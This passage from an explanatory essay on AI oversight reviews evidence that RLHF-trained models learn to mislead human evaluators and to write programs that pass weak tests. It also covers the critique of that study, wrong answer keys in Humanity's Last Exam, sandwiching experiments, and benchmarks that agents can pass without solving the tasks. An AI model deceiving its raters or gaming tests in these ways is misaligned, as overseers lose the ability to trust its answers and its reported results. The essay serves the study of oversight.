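| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Real accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

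Evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on its programs than before. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One passed every such test but only 26.8% of the full set that came with the problem.

The programming result is evidence about weak tests as much as about weak raters. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The rule agreed with human judgments almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

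### What later work changed

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the question-answering experiments. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

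In the formula, c couldn't rise much because the model lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model lacked that information too, so it could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, after staying near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to have mattered a lot.

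This is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary training produced the effect, but it leaves part of the question open. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their model's remaining wrong answers might have become more convincing. They also reran only one of the three experiments. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to a short length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

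The original researchers reply to the critique in a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They say that shortened inputs are common in training software. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate hurried raters, who can't check a long document for every answer. Many raters do work this way, but the 2024 paper presents the setup as standard practice and doesn't mention the missing passages.

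Both sides accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. The experiments by Wen and colleagues are therefore best read as showing what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can work out the answer. They don't show how often this occurs in commercial training, and the measured effect is probably inflated.

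### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key written by experts ought to be more reliable than ratings, which are often hasty. Humanity's Last Exam was meant to provide such a key, with 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees then judged whether the question met the guidelines, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify the full solution.

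Filtering a question set down to the ones models fail also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 of those 950 and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty questions, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%. Careful reviewers could remove them afterward, but only by working through the solutions.

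In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

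The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with lower figures. They recruited students from top US universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, and estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the whole test. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, they estimated about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure may therefore come from how each side settled disagreements. They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and don't appear in the literature, and that some questions ask only for the best of the listed options. They plan an updated version called HLE-Rolling.

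The point about laboratory experience is reasonable, but if outside experts can't confirm the test's answer to a question, they also can't tell whether a model that gives a different answer is wrong.

A larger re-check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problems go beyond chemistry and biology. Teams of experts examined all 2,500 questions, using AI models' answers as extra evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected the wording or explanation rather than the answer. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain could come from using models in the checking, which might have drawn experts toward answers that models tend to give. But experts made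 the final decisions, and we would expect large gains on the faulty questions if the corrections were right.

Wrong answer keys do more harm as models improve. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 85%, and it can only score higher by reproducing the mistakes. A developer who used the same keys to assign training rewards would reward the model for giving those wrong answers.

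### Scoring non-experts against experts

Ratings and answer keys both raise the question of how far people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a way to measure this, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, which is why Cotra called the design "sandwiching". The non-experts use the model to get the best answers they can, with no help from the experts, who only score the results at the end.

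Like the mortgage borrower, the non-experts have a capable but unreliable assistant and no way to look up the truth. But here someone else knows the correct answers, so researchers can count the errors the non-experts missed. They can also compare the aided non-experts with the model alone to see whether human judgment adds anything, and with experts to see how far the non-experts still fall short.

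Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys and published estimates of expert scores instead of recruiting experts. Participants answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from academic and professional exams. The other was about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
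|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, closing 55% to 63% of the gap to the experts' scores. Some of them asked the model for a quotation and checked it against the story, or asked about each option separately to see whether its answers contradicted each other.

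These results come from eight people, four for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded two others, the best performer in each group, because someone who already does better than the model isn't a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real supervisors of an advanced AI wouldn't. Even when the four people's combined vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

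In 2022, people added about ten points to a model's best score, but in the 2026 experiment that offered people two possible answers from GPT-5-mini, those who had the suggestions hardly beat the model alone. The tasks and the kinds of help were different, so these results don't establish a decline in what people add.

Researchers have also made the design more realistic. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested nine kinds of AI help for people rating factual accuracy, including one that showed them opposing AI arguments. Each kind had its own group of raters, and the researchers ran a new unaided group because performance can vary with the time of day or week. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) replaced multiple-choice questions with software tasks. Non-experts told a model what they wanted a program to do, and expert supervision was the standard.

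Finding people to fill the expert role is getting harder. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone did far better than the doctors, most of whom were specialists. Researchers could still mark the answers because they knew the diagnoses, but an unsolved problem may have no answer key or better expert. Bowman and colleagues hope to develop methods where experts can catch the mistakes, then use them where nobody can, but this kind of experiment can't show that a method will still work there.

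AI companies don't seem to have adopted such oversight protocols yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading lab using them in production. These protocols are presumably formal methods such as debates between AIs, since OpenAI already runs an AI critic on its own code.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

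A computer can grade AI's answers to many of the hardest tasks without a human rater. It can run a program, compare a number with a known result or check a formal proof, and developers can use the outcome as the reward. In the formula, a perfect test approves every right answer and no wrong ones, so the reward depends only on accuracy.

In an extra experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing the full set of tests. Both became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators much less than those of the models trained on the flawed rewards. Where people still have to judge, AI critics and checkable explanations can help. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues also suggests that simply showing the checker the relevant document can fix some apparent failures of oversight.

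Partial knowledge can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that no single expert can answer, but where a specialist can often rule out a wrong option. Suppose every question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI's answer is wrong, the specialist will rule it out a third of the time. So if specialists rule out 10% of the AI's answers, the AI is wrong on about 30% of the questions, even though nobody has identified the other 20% that are wrong. The estimate will be off if specialists tend to rule out the most obviously wrong options.

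However, automatic marking depends on the quality of the test. The misleading programs in the main experiment came from a reward based on two simple tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), quoted in the LessWrong discussion *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, found similar gaps in widely used tests of AI agents. One coding test had too few test cases, a second counted empty responses as successes, and a third let agents score 100% without solving the tasks. A model trained against tests like these could learn to exploit the gaps.

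A correct result also doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for choosing the right answer, its arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". Users who need to know why an answer is right would still need somebody to judge the argument. Some outcomes, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, may also come years too late to train on.

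Humanity's Last Exam is marked automatically by a model that compares each answer with the key, so the only human judgment is in the key. This makes thorough checking practical. If developers use a question 1,000 times, an hour spent verifying its answer works out to less than four seconds per use. But after two rounds of expert review, Zhai and colleagues still couldn't say whether 689 of the questions, more than a quarter of the test, were valid.
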